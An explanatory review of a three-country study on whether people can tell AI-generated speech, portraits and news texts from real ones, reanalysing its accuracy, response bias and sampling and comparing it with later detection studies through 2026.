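# Can people recognise AI-generated media? The three-country study by Frank and colleagues (IEEE S&P 2024)

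## How the study was designed and who took part

AI-generated media are speech, images, video or text produced by a generative model, a program that learns from human-made examples to create new material of the same kind. In the summer of 2022, a German research team presented 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China with a mix of AI-generated and human-made speech, portraits and news texts, and asked them which was which. Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* that people in nearly every group did about as well as they would have by guessing.

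Computer scientists had already built many automatic detectors, which look for the statistical traces a generator leaves. Far fewer studies had tested how well people do unaided, and most of those covered a single medium. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, asked 315 paid respondents to judge portraits as real or synthetic, one at a time, and measured an accuracy of 48.2%. Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic faces*, an earlier account of the same experiment, report recruiting these people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. This was a convenience sample, made up of people who are quick and cheap to recruit and not selected to represent a population. The experiment did not test whether voices and texts would fool people as well as faces do, or whether a broader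 public in several countries would do better.

Whether people can recognise AI-generated media matters in practice. Nightingale and Farid recount that before the 2020 US elections, a 17-year-old invented a candidate for Congress, took the portrait from a website that generates faces, and got Twitter to verify the account. In the CISPA Helmholtz Center press release *New results in AI research* (Koltermann, 2024), study co-author Lea Schönherr said the team turned to people because new methods of generating media keep making automatic recognition harder, so much depends on whether a human can tell what is AI-generated.

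The team set itself three research questions:

1. Can people identify media from state-of-the-art generators?
2. Which demographic factors, such as age and education, influence their accuracy?
3. Which cognitive factors do so?

Before collecting data, Frank and colleagues filed a preregistration, a public record of their hypotheses and planned analyses, so that they could not quietly fit their predictions to the results. They predicted that generated images would convince people most, audio less and text least. They disclosed one departure from the plan. They had meant to run their regression analysis on the raw ratings as well as on accuracy, but ran it only on accuracy for lack of space. This is a modest loss, because the ratings also record how sure people were.

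The paper has eight authors. Joel Frank, Franziska Herbert, Jonas Ricker and Asja Fischer worked at Ruhr University Bochum, Schönherr and Thorsten Holz at CISPA, Thorsten Eisenhofer at TU Berlin and Markus Dürmuth at Leibniz University Hannover. The German Research Foundation paid for part of the work through CASA, Bochum's Cluster of Excellence for IT security, and the federal research ministry gave two more grants. Frank and colleagues released a preprint in December 2023. Schönherr and Holz presented the results in San Francisco in May 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference. The survey had ended twenty months earlier, which is a long time in this field.

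### How the team made the clips, faces and news texts

A stimulus is one item that a participant judges. In this study, each stimulus was an audio clip, a portrait or a news text. The three media needed quite different preparation.

The audio clips were excerpts from literature. The team made the artificial ones with two models in sequence. The first, Tacotron 2, which Shen, Pang and colleagues introduced in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (2017), takes written text and predicts a mel spectrogram, a chart of how strong each band of frequencies is from moment to moment. The second, HiFi-GAN, turns that chart into a playable waveform. Kong, Kim and Bae, who presented it in *HiFi-GAN* (2020), built it to be both fast and faithful, and it produces speech about 168 times faster than real time on a single graphics processor. Neither model was unusual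 in 2022. Shen and colleagues had already obtained a listener rating of 4.53 for Tacotron 2 with a different model for the second step, against 4.58 for professional recordings.

Frank's team trained this pipeline separately for English, German and Mandarin, using a speech corpus in each language. The audio results therefore come from three different artificial voices, which may not have been equally good. A difference between German and American listeners could come from the listeners or from the voices.

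The team took all its portraits from an existing collection by Nightingale and Farid, using 16 pairs of one real and one artificial face. The artificial faces came from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, in which two models train against each other. A generator produces images, a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and the generator adjusts until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, designed StyleGAN2 to remove the characteristic artefacts in images from the first version.

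The selection of images also made the task harder. Nightingale and Farid had screened out artificial faces with visible flaws. To find a real counterpart for each of their 400 synthetic faces, Nightingale and colleagues used a neural network to search for the most similar people in NVIDIA's *Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ)*, a set of 70,000 portraits from the photo site Flickr. From the closest candidates, they picked by hand one without a busy background or other people. This is good experimental practice, since participants could otherwise score well by noticing that only the real photographs include other people. Because of the screening, participants in the image condition saw StyleGAN2's better output, and people who meet unselected faces online will sometimes have an easier time.

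The team generated the artificial news texts with Davinci, the most capable version of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. They gave the model the headline and a short summary of a real news item and had it write a full paragraph. The human-written texts came from National Public Radio in the United States, Tagesschau in Germany and China Central Television. Since the artificial paragraphs also dealt with real events, participants could not tell the texts apart by topic and had to rely on the writing or on details that looked wrong. One of the printed examples is a short, sober report on an earthquake off Fukushima, which gives the magnitude, the number of households without power and a later correction to that number.

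GPT-3's training set contained very unequal amounts of the three languages. English made up 93.69% of the documents and Chinese 0.16%. One would expect the Chinese texts to be worse as a result, so the text condition tests a common belief in the field that generated media are much better in English than in other languages.

### What a participant did

Participants first received information about the purpose of the study and a consent form, so they knew that some of what they would see or hear was artificial and that their task was to identify it. The survey software then randomly assigned each participant to audio, images or text. Each person judged only one medium, so comparisons between media, such as faces and voices, are between different groups of people. If the split was even, each of the nine combinations of country and medium had about 290 participants with usable data.

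Each participant judged 30 or 32 stimuli, depending on the medium, without the context in which they would normally appear. Participants rated each stimulus on a scale from −3 ("definitely non-human") through 0 ("unsure") to +3 ("definitely human"). Half of the stimuli were AI-generated. The team did not tell participants this proportion, since they could then have counted their answers and evened them out towards the end.

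The even split also sets the chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing, at 50%. This holds even if a person favours one answer. Someone who flips a coin for each clip will be right about half of the time, and so will someone who calls every clip human, because half of the clips are human.

After the stimuli came the questionnaires, which supply the material for the third research question. A three-question test measured cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a first intuitive answer before giving it. Other scales covered:

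- generalized trust, a person's readiness to trust people in general;
- holistic as opposed to analytic thinking, a trait on which psychologists have contrasted Asian and Western cultures;
- media literacy, in four parts that separate consuming media from making them, and technical skill from critical judgement;
- political orientation, by way of an index of materialist values;
- familiarity with deepfakes, as participants themselves reported it.

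Somewhere in the survey sat an attention check, an item that told people which answer to tick. Anyone who ticked another one was out.

Checks for inattention matter more than usual here because a bored participant and one who cannot tell real media from AI-generated media produce the same data. The pay is somewhat worrying. The panel company calculated a cost of €2.70 per completed survey but did not disclose how much of that participants received. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the pay may be below the minimum wage in at least one of the countries.

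### Who took part, and what "representative" means

Kantar, a market research company, recruited the participants between June and September 2022 from its online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. It used national quotas. In quota sampling, the company works out how many people in each category, such as women or people over 65, the sample needs to match the national population, then admits people until each category is full. According to the Pew Research Center, one vendor may set quotas for sex and age separately, while another sets them for each combination of the two.

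| | USA | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 1,001 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Kept after cleaning | 822 | 875 | 912 |
| Aged 18–34 | 21.3% | 21.2% | 41.6% |
| Aged 65 or older | 26.0% | 26.2% | 2.5% |
| Low education | 3.3% | 13.6% | 3.9% |
| High education | 54.3% | 31.7% | 66.7% |

In total, 3,002 people completed the survey, which is the figure usually given for the study, but the analysis includes only 2,609 of them. (Koltermann and CASA's *New Findings from AI Research* (2024) both give 922 for China, but only 912 is consistent with the total they print.) The researchers excluded the other 393 people because their total time fell outside the 95% interval for their country and medium, or because they gave every stimulus the same rating.

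The exclusions removed 18% of the Americans, 12.5% of the Germans and 9% of the Chinese. A time filter of that kind should remove about 5% of participants in each country, so identical ratings probably explain most of the American exclusions. Some people who gave identical ratings were surely clicking through without paying attention, but others may have found all thirty clips convincing. Dropping them can hardly have changed the average accuracy, because anyone who gives the same verdict throughout scores exactly 50%. But it may have removed some of the participants most inclined to answer "human".

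The paper's title calls the study representative, but survey methodologists would object to that word whatever quotas were used. A quota sample resembles the population in the characteristics that have quotas, but in other respects it resembles the people who join survey panels. The *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* (2010), from a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, notes that researchers who work with online panels generally agree that the panels have significant biases. According to Research Live's *AAPOR sounds note of caution over non-probability online panels*, the report advised that "claims of 'representativeness' should be avoided". Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, repeated this advice at the association's conference in May 2026.

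The Chinese sample also missed its quotas by a wide margin. Only 23 of the 912 Chinese participants (2.5%) were 65 or older. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the Seventh National Population Census (No. 5)* (2021) puts that age group at 13.5% of the population, or about 16.5% of everyone aged 15 and over. The gap in education was larger. Two thirds of the sample fell into the "high" education group, while about 19% of Chinese people aged 25 to 64 had a tertiary qualification in 2020, according to the OECD's *Education at a Glance 2022* (2022).

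Frank and colleagues acknowledge the shortfall but argue that a sample of internet users still covers the group that matters, because people mostly encounter generated media online. This argument works fairly well for age. *The 50th Statistical Report on China's Internet Development* (2022), from CNNIC, the country's official internet registry, found that 25.8% of users were 50 or older in June 2022, the month the survey began. Excluding users under 20, who hardly figure in a survey of adults, raises that share to roughly 31%, close to the sample's 30.6%. People over 65 may still be underrepresented, but the published age brackets do not line up closely enough to show by how much.

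The Chinese participants were far better educated than even Chinese internet users, let alone the Chinese population. According to CNNIC's *The 46th Statistical Report on Internet Development in China* (2020), 18.8% of users had a college diploma or higher. Excluding under-20s raises this only to about 23%. If education helps people spot artificial media, the participants' scores overstate how well Chinese internet users in general can do it.

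Frank and colleagues also try to correct the problem statistically. Their regression model estimates the influence of age and education within each country and uses the estimates for one country to inform those for another. This is a sensible way to treat sparse data, but it cannot make up for missing participants. The 23 older Chinese participants were spread over three media, about eight per medium, so the model's estimates for older Chinese people depend heavily on data from younger Chinese people and from older Americans and Germans.

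## What the answers show about accuracy, bias and personal traits

Participants' average accuracy, the share of all stimuli they classified correctly, ranged from 45.9% to 59.2% across the nine groups. Frank and colleagues also published more informative percentages, which show how often participants rated each kind of stimulus as human, counting any rating from +1 to +3.

| Medium | Country | Accuracy | Real stimuli rated human | AI-generated stimuli rated human |
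|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | USA | 50.57% | 73.67% | 72.20% |
| Audio | Germany | 59.15% | 76.91% | 58.93% |
| Audio | China | 51.73% | 58.14% | 54.93% |
| Images | USA | 48.58% | 74.23% | 77.70% |
| Images | Germany | 45.90% | 70.86% | 78.64% |
| Images | China | 49.93% | 61.14% | 61.17% |
| Text | USA | 51.50% | 72.70% | 70.28% |
| Text | Germany | 54.48% | 67.52% | 59.27% |
| Text | China | 52.45% | 67.88% | 62.75% |

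The percentages are also safer to use than the paper's mean ratings, which are inconsistent. In the summary statistics, the mean rating for real audio is 0.61 points higher among Americans than among Germans on the seven-point scale, but in the comparison between countries the difference is 0.03.

Frank and colleagues do not state how they scored a rating of 0 ("unsure") when calculating accuracy. Counting every answer other than "human" as "machine" reproduces all nine accuracies from the percentages to within 0.4 points, so the team probably scored "unsure" that way or received few such answers.

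### Three meanings of "indistinguishable"

Frank and colleagues conclude that AI-generated media are almost indistinguishable from real media. "Indistinguishable" can mean three things here, and the data support some of them better than others.

Accuracy was close to 50% in every group except the Germans who listened to audio, if 54.48% for German text counts as close.

All nine groups took most AI-generated stimuli for human-made, at rates from 54.93% to 78.64%. These rates alone do not show that people cannot tell the two apart, because the same people also took most of the real stimuli for human-made, and someone who answered "human" every time would have a rate of 100%.

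Only Americans and Germans looking at portraits clearly took AI-generated stimuli for human-made *more often than real ones*. Chinese participants rated real and AI-generated portraits as human at nearly the same rate, and for audio and text every group rated the real stimuli as human more often. Frank and colleagues write in their abstract that AI-generated media are "rated as more likely to be human-generated" in all countries and media. A reader could easily take this for the stronger claim that AI-generated media were rated as human more often than real media, but Frank and colleagues make clear in their conclusion that they mean more likely human than machine.

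### Separating ability from leaning

Accuracy alone does not show whether people answered at random or leaned heavily towards one answer. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two. Let H be the share of real stimuli that people call human and F the share of AI-generated stimuli that they call human. Then:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

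The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity measures how well people distinguish the two kinds of stimuli, regardless of which answer they generally favour, and a value of zero means they can't distinguish them at all. A negative c means people lean towards answering "human".

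Frank and colleagues do not report d′ or c, but one can calculate both from their pooled percentages. For German audio, z(0.7691) is 0.74 and z(0.5893) is 0.23, so d′ is about 0.5 and c about −0.5. A listener with that sensitivity and no bias toward either answer would be right about 60% of the time. For American images, z(0.7423) is 0.65 and z(0.7770) is 0.76, so d′ is about −0.1 and c about −0.7. The Americans could hardly tell real faces from generated ones, and they called generated faces real slightly more often than they did real faces.

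Participants leaned towards answering "human", even though Frank and colleagues describe most of them as simply guessing. Americans called 70% to 78% of the stimuli human, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. By the same calculation, c lies between −0.57 and −0.71 for the three American groups, between −0.34 and −0.67 for the German ones and between −0.17 and −0.40 for the Chinese ones. The Americans leaned furthest in every medium. This leaning is reasonable, because the participants did not know what proportion of the stimuli was human, and people who expect most voices and faces to be real will answer "human" when in doubt.

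The response bias may also depend on how researchers set up the task. Nightingale and colleagues, whose portraits Frank's team reused, found no such bias among their own participants. They first showed participants examples of real and synthetic faces in a short tutorial, then asked them to choose between two answers. Frank and colleagues used a graded scale and describe no tutorial.

The answers carried so little information that they resembled guesses. If every participant had guessed on 30 stimuli, chance would have given their scores a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points. The actual standard deviations were 9.4 to 11.8 points for everything except German audio. Some participants may therefore have had modest skill, or consistently misread the stimuli, but few could have been experts. For German audio the standard deviation was 14 points, so some listeners could evidently hear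 a difference that others missed.

### The German voices and the failed prediction

Frank and colleagues suspect that German listeners did better because the German artificial voice was worse. The researchers thought it sounded more "robotic" and noisier than the others, but they call this evidence anecdotal and draw no firm conclusion about the cause. The rest of the data fit this explanation. German listeners accepted real clips about as often as Americans did but accepted artificial clips 13 points less often. The German participants were not better at detection in general, since those who judged portraits had the lowest accuracy of all nine groups.

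Images convinced people most, as the researchers had predicted, but they concluded that audio, not text, was the least convincing. They offer two explanations. First, a language model can expand a headline into a paragraph in many equally good ways, whereas a speech model must match a given text exactly and also get pitch and rhythm right. Second, GPT-3 was far larger than the speech model and was trained on far more data.

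Those explanations may be sound, but the finding they explain is weak outside Germany. Frank and colleagues report that artificial audio remains the easiest to identify even without the German data. That advantage comes from Chinese listeners, who were more suspicious of audio in general and called fewer clips human, whether artificial or real. In overall accuracy, both Americans and Chinese did about one point better on text than on audio, the order the team had predicted. It would be unwise to rank the two media on gaps this small.

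GPT-3 had little training in Chinese, yet Chinese readers scored only one point higher than American readers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Frank and colleagues infer that English-language generation is not as far ahead as researchers commonly assume. This is reasonable for the material they used, but the texts were short (90 to 100 words in English and German, 130 to 140 characters in Chinese), and a weak model's flaws are less likely to show in one paragraph than in a full article.

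### Why the faces scored below chance

Only the German participants clearly did worse than random guessing on images, although Frank and colleagues write that participants in all three countries did. The German result was 4.1 percentage points below chance, which is too large a gap to be explained by who happened to take part. The choice of images may have contributed, because the study used only 16 artificial faces and a few very convincing ones would lower the average. The American result is borderline for a group of roughly 290 people, and the Chinese shortfall of 0.07 points is effectively zero.

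In Nightingale and Farid's first experiment, accuracy was already slightly below chance, at 48.2%. In a second, they taught 219 new participants to look for common flaws in synthetic faces and told them after each image whether they had been right. Accuracy rose to 59.0%, which the researchers call a slight improvement. In a third, they asked people how trustworthy the faces looked and were surprised that the synthetic faces got higher ratings than the real ones.

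A later reanalysis of the first experiment largely explains the shortfall. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) split the answers by the race of the face. Participants had judged 69.5% of the White AI-generated faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the real White faces. For all other faces, the two rates were nearly equal, at 50.5% and 51.3%. Participants were therefore right about roughly 41% of the White faces and 50% of the rest. Miller and colleagues use the term "AI hyperrealism" for this tendency to judge AI-generated faces to be human more often than real ones. They found it again when they repeated the test with 124 White Americans and only White faces. Participants judged 65.9% of the AI-generated faces to be human, compared with 51.1% of the real ones.

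Miller and colleagues base their explanation on face-space theory, which treats every face as a point in a space with many dimensions. An average face sits at the centre, typical faces cluster around it and distinctive faces lie further out. About 69% of the photographs used to train StyleGAN2, the model that generated these portraits, showed White people. They argue that the model therefore reproduces what is statistically typical of White faces, and so creates White faces that lie unusually close to the centre.

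To test this, they had 610 people rate the same faces on 14 attributes without telling them that some were artificial. These people rated the AI-generated faces as more average, more familiar, more attractive and less memorable than the real ones. Participants in the earlier test had evidently taken regular proportions and a sense of familiarity as signs of a real person, although both were more common in the artificial faces.

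A simple machine-learning model that used only these human ratings then sorted 94% of the faces correctly. The artificial faces were therefore not strictly "indistinguishable" from real ones, since people could see the differences but misread them. The model had an advantage over any single viewer because it used averages from about twenty raters per attribute.

Miller and colleagues found that the people who misjudged the most AI-generated faces tended to be the most confident in their answers about those faces.

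Hyperrealism may account for the American image result in Frank's study. The 16 pairs of portraits were balanced across four ethnic groups, so about four pairs should have shown White faces. If the 17-point gap from the first experiment applied to those four pairs and the others had no gap, participants would have called artificial faces human about 4 points more often overall, which is close to the American gap of 3.5 points. But the German gap was 7.8 points and the Chinese gap was zero, so something else must also have affected the results. Frank and colleagues publish no breakdown by ethnicity that could test this explanation.

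The effect does not seem to extend to all AI-generated media. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) reports no such effect for cloned voices, which agrees with Frank's audio results. Even for faces, the effect may depend on the generator. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) reports that people judged real faces to be real more often than they did faces from diffusion models, a newer type of image generator, and questions whether averageness is the right explanation.

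### Who did better

Frank and colleagues used a Bayesian multilevel regression to find out whether certain kinds of people recognise AI-generated media better. The model estimates p, a participant's probability of classifying a stimulus correctly, from four influences:

logit(p) = country + education + age + time per stimulus

The logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), maps probabilities onto an unlimited scale, so that influences can be added together without pushing p below 0% or above 100%. The model is "multilevel" because each country's estimates draw on data from the others, and it assumes that people in neighbouring age brackets behave more alike than people decades apart. "Bayesian" means that the result for each influence is a range of values weighted by plausibility, instead of a single best estimate. The team analysed real and AI-generated stimuli separately, which is key to understanding the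 results.

Age mattered mainly for German audio, where the average predicted probability of a correct answer fell steadily from 68.58% in the youngest age group to 50.99% in the oldest. The next largest declines were about three percentage points each, for German images (47.23% to 44.15%) and Chinese text (53.28% to 50.50%). German participants with more education did slightly better on audio, but the ranges for the education groups overlapped.

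Frank and colleagues conclude that demographic differences appear only when artificial media have noticeable flaws. The reasoning is sound, since being better at hearing flaws doesn't help when there are none to hear, but the evidence comes from one poor artificial voice in one country. Hearing loss or poor loudspeakers among older listeners could also have contributed to the difference. The team could not check the equipment because most people in the audio group did not say what device they had used.

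The researchers added the psychological traits to the model one at a time. The table gives the average estimates for the four traits that had a consistent influence in all three media. A positive number means that people with more of the trait were right more often.

| Trait | Audio: real | Audio: AI | Images: real | Images: AI | Text: real | Text: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | −0.14 | +0.17 | −0.22 | +0.17 | −0.09 | +0.16 |
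| Generalized trust | +0.16 | −0.11 | +0.11 | −0.11 | +0.09 | −0.10 |
| Familiarity with deepfakes | +0.85 | −0.68 | −0.36 | +0.22 | −0.30 | +0.18 |
| Critical skill with one's own media | +0.09 | −0.19 | +0.08 | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.10 |

The two numbers have opposite signs in every row and every medium. People who scored high on cognitive reflection recognised more of the AI-generated stimuli, but they also mistook more real ones for AI-generated. Trusting people recognised fewer of the AI-generated stimuli and mistook fewer real ones.

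This is the pattern that a shift in response bias produces. A trait that only makes people readier to answer "machine" will make them right more often about artificial stimuli and wrong more often about real ones, and on the logit scale the two changes will add up to zero. If the trait improved detection, the sum would be clearly above zero. For cognitive reflection the sums are +0.03, −0.05 and +0.07, and for trust they are +0.05, 0.00 and −0.01. These are small compared with the uncertainty of the estimates, which is about ±0.1 for each cognitive reflection figure. Frank and colleagues had expected reflective people to be better at recognising AI-generated media, but reflective people were instead more suspicious of real and artificial media alike.

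People who said they were more familiar with deepfakes were more likely to accept audio as human but more suspicious of images and text. Other parts of the media literacy questionnaire also gave mixed results. People with more technical skill in using media accepted more portraits as human, both real and AI-generated. Those better able to view media messages critically were more suspicious of images but less suspicious of text. Technical skill in making media hardly mattered.

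Results for political orientation were also unclear. Participants with more materialist values, which the team treats as a sign of conservatism, were more suspicious of images and less suspicious of text. Frank and colleagues write in their discussion that these participants were worse at identifying forged images, but their regression table shows the opposite. Holistic thinking had very small effects. The expected cultural contrast in holistic thinking did not appear, as the German sample scored highest (4.97 on a seven-point scale), ahead of the Chinese (4.89) and the American (4.73).

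The countries differ in much the same way as trusting and suspicious people do. Frank and colleagues observe that when one of two countries does better on AI-generated stimuli, the other often does better on real ones, so their overall accuracies are close. The United States and China are a clear example. The Chinese participants' greater suspicion fits their cognitive reflection scores, which averaged 1.49 out of 3, against 1.04 in Germany and 0.49 in the United States. But they were also the most trusting of the three samples, which should have made them less suspicious, so the measured traits do not explain the national difference.

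Trust, cognitive reflection and familiarity with deepfakes affect which answer people prefer but have little effect on how often they are right. This distinction between bias and sensitivity explains how two seemingly contradictory statements by the researchers can both be correct. In the abstract, they write that these traits "significantly influence participants' decisions". In the press release by Koltermann, co-author Thorsten Holz says that "very few factors" explain whether people are better at recognising AI-generated media. In the paper's conclusion, the researchers go further and claim that these traits affect "the ability to discern" human from artificial media, but the regression does not support this.

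## Whether the result holds for other material and newer generators

Frank and colleagues measured how well people taking a survey judged one small set of clips, faces and paragraphs from the generators of 2022. People often cite the study as proof that humans can't recognise AI-generated media, but that broader conclusion assumes that the items were typical, that recognising such media is about as hard in daily life as in the survey, and that later generators are at least as convincing.

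### Other clips, faces and texts

The roughly 290 people in each condition all judged the same small set of items, either 15 real and 15 generated clips or texts in each language, or the 16 pairs of portraits. A few unusual items could therefore shift the average for the whole group.

Suppose a study uses 15 artificial clips. Half of all listeners recognise each of 12 clips as artificial, as they would by guessing, and 95% recognise the other three because of a glitch. The average for the 15 clips is then 59%. If people also get half of the real clips right, overall accuracy is 54.5%, which is what German readers scored on text. If only 5% of listeners recognised those three clips instead, accuracy would fall to 45.5%, slightly below the German result for images. Recruiting ten times as many listeners would not remove this effect, because they would all hear the same three clips.

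The regression that Frank and colleagues published can't be used to detect this problem, because it models each participant's number of correct answers and has no term for differences between items. Its uncertainty ranges therefore cover the choice of people but not the choice of items. With 290 people whose scores have a standard deviation of about 10 points, the choice of people makes the average uncertain by about 0.6 points. If the items' difficulty also had a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of 30 items would add 1.8 points, three times as much.

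Accuracy can vary widely from one image to another. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people tried to tell real photographs from images made by Midjourney v7, a commercial image generator. They were right 54% of the time on average, but accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%. Each image received only about 39 judgments, so chance explains some of that spread, but not all of it.

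The small number of items matters most for comparisons between countries. Participants in all three countries saw the same portraits, so a difference in the image results must come from the viewers or their screens. The voices and texts differed between countries, so differences in those results could also come from the items. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix, explaining that the country term in their model absorbs general differences such as the quality of the generators. To separate the effects of the participants from those of the items, a study would need many more clips per language, from several voices, and a statistical model that treats both items and participants as samples.

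How the team chose the items also affects what other material the results apply to. For the texts, the researchers took 30 articles per country, generated up to five fakes of each and drew 15 at random, so the results should hold for GPT-3's ordinary output under those settings. The faces, by contrast, had passed a check for visible flaws. Pavão also hand-picked images, and defends this by noting that people who share AI-generated portraits tend to post their most realistic ones too. This argument is good for images meant to deceive, but weaker for the many that people post without much care.

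The result may also depend on subject matter. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers recognised 58.6% of AI-written fake news as machine-made, but only 44.6% of true AI-written texts. Readers apparently treat an implausible story as a sign of a machine. GPT-3's paragraphs in the 2022 study were based on real headlines, so they gave readers less of this clue. Wholly invented stories might have been easier to spot.

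### From the survey to daily life

Participants knew to expect fakes and saw every item out of context. Frank and colleagues speculate that people would do worse in daily life, where nobody tells them to look for fakes.

A small experiment by Kober and colleagues, included in Ramos's (2026) review of recent detection studies, *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, supports them. In it, 21 women chatted with either a person or a chatbot. Their accuracy was 85% when they knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot and 52% when they did not. Viewing time may also matter. Pavão's participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each image, much longer than most people do while scrolling, and their fast answers were close to random.

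People may do better in daily life than in the study because they have more evidence. They can check who posted a picture, search for an earlier copy or ask others. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members work out together whether pictures and videos are AI-generated. Some posters already know the answer and post the item as a challenge. After twelve hours, a bot summarises the community's opinion and then publishes the answer. On 285 such posts between May 2025 and April 2026, the community was right 72.3% of the time, compared with 58% for always answering "real".

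Unlike the survey's participants, the forum's members leaned towards judging posts to be AI-generated. They recognised 80% of the AI-generated posts but only 67% of the real ones. Over the year, their odds of mistaking a real post for AI rose by about 16% a month. Their recognition of AI-generated posts improved at a similar rate, though that trend was less certain, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

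Pooling opinions probably helped. Individual commenters who gave reasons were right 66% of the time, while a majority vote was right on 85% of the posts with at least four such comments. But only 27 posts had that many, and on the 20 posts with exactly three, the majority was right just 45% of the time.

Source tracing appeared in 3.9% of individual comments and 20.6% of the bot's summaries of whole discussions. Elmas takes this to mean that the community filters for reliable evidence. The gap could also arise simply because each discussion contains several comments. If each comment has a 3.9% chance of tracing the source, a discussion with six comments has a 21% chance of containing at least one that does. Either way, one member who finds the original photograph can answer the question for everyone. The 72.3% may understate what a community can do, because the rules for challenge posts forbid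 giving away the answer in the comments, which discourages members from linking to the source.

But these members had gone to a forum about fakes, so they were even more alert than the survey's participants. The forum shows how much context helps people who are already suspicious, whereas the authors' guess is about people who are not. To test that guess, researchers would have to hide the purpose of the study and mix fakes into an ordinary feed at a realistic rate. Accuracy would be a poor measure in such a study, because someone who believes everything in a feed with 5% fakes is right 95% of the time.

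### Newer generators

Frank and colleagues wrote that their conclusions had an "expiration date". During their study, diffusion models were already replacing the type of image generator they had tested.

Later reviews still find low average accuracy. *As good as chance*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, puts overall accuracy at 55.5%, with an interval from 48.9% to 62.1%, and concludes that people perform at chance level. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies of faces, found an average of 56.1% and concluded that people do better than chance. The conclusions differ mainly because the second estimate is more precise. Results also vary widely between studies in both analyses. For audio, the interval in the 2024 analysis runs from 38% to 83%, so average accuracy could be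 well below chance or well above it.

Ramos's April 2026 review covers 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. Of their 34 accuracy estimates, eight were reliably above 50% and one was reliably below. The other 25 don't show that raters were guessing, because Ramos based each margin of error on the number of raters, and several studies had fewer than ten. With eight raters, the margin is almost 30 percentage points in either direction. Two raters who identified AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy therefore do not count as reliably above chance.

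The results differed clearly by medium. All three of Ramos's estimates for voices were reliably above 50%, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text.

#### Voices and texts

Voice results vary widely, but many are above chance. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that a large share of earlier studies found accuracies between 60% and 80%. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners caught about 73% of the fakes. It also describes another experiment in which listeners were right about 60% of the time on clones from a commercial system. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports a much lower figure, 37.5%, but it tested scam calls on only 22 people.

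Whether a cloned voice sounds like a particular person is a separate question from whether it sounds human. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, played listeners pairs of recordings and asked whether both came from the same speaker. Listeners answered "different" 41% of the time when one recording was a clone of the speaker in the other, and 31% of the time when both were real recordings of one person.

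Results for text have changed less since 2022. According to *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), evaluators in a study by Richter and Larsson recognised 67% of human-written texts and as few as 32% of machine-written ones. They therefore accepted both kinds as human about equally often, as American readers had done in 2022. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments on news texts, most of them from six language models up to GPT-4o, and found no reliable sign that readers could tell human-written from machine-written texts. Their evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests because about 98% of the texts were machine-written. The human-written ones probably received fewer than fifty judgments, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

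#### Two results that seem to conflict

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found far higher accuracy than in any group in the 2022 study. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits, half of them real and half from ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3, with a mean accuracy of 85.2%. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which reanalyses public data on portraits from the same two generators, reports accuracy of 85.7% for real photographs and 84.7% for artificial ones.

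Accuracy fell with age, by 0.6 percentage points per year among people on phones and 0.2 among those on computers. On phones, this amounts to a gap of about 24 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. This supports Frank and colleagues' suggestion that age matters when fakes have noticeable flaws.

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) seem to report the reverse in *DF26*, subtitled "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". Their collection, released in September 2026, contains videos of a single person speaking, from seven recent generators. An estimated 118 students, mostly from technical universities, watched muted five-second clips and recognised 52.6% of the generated ones, which the researchers call near chance.

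That description applies only to the fakes. The students also recognised 76.0% of the real clips, so with equal numbers of each, their accuracy averages about 64%. The right baseline for the fakes is about 24%, not 50%. The students called 24% of the real clips fake, and would have called about the same share of the generated clips fake if they had seen no difference. They actually called the generated clips fake more than twice as often.

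The table compares these results by sensitivity (d′), calculated from the pooled percentages. The last two rows cover older collections of manipulated videos that Shykula and colleagues showed to the same students.

| Material | Source | Real recognised | AI recognised | Average | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v7 images | Pavão | 55.8% | 51.8% | 53.8% | 0.2 |
| ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits | Kim and Kim | 85.7% | 84.7% | 85.2% | 2.1 |
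| DF26 videos | Shykula and colleagues | 76.0% | 52.6% | 64.3% | 0.8 |
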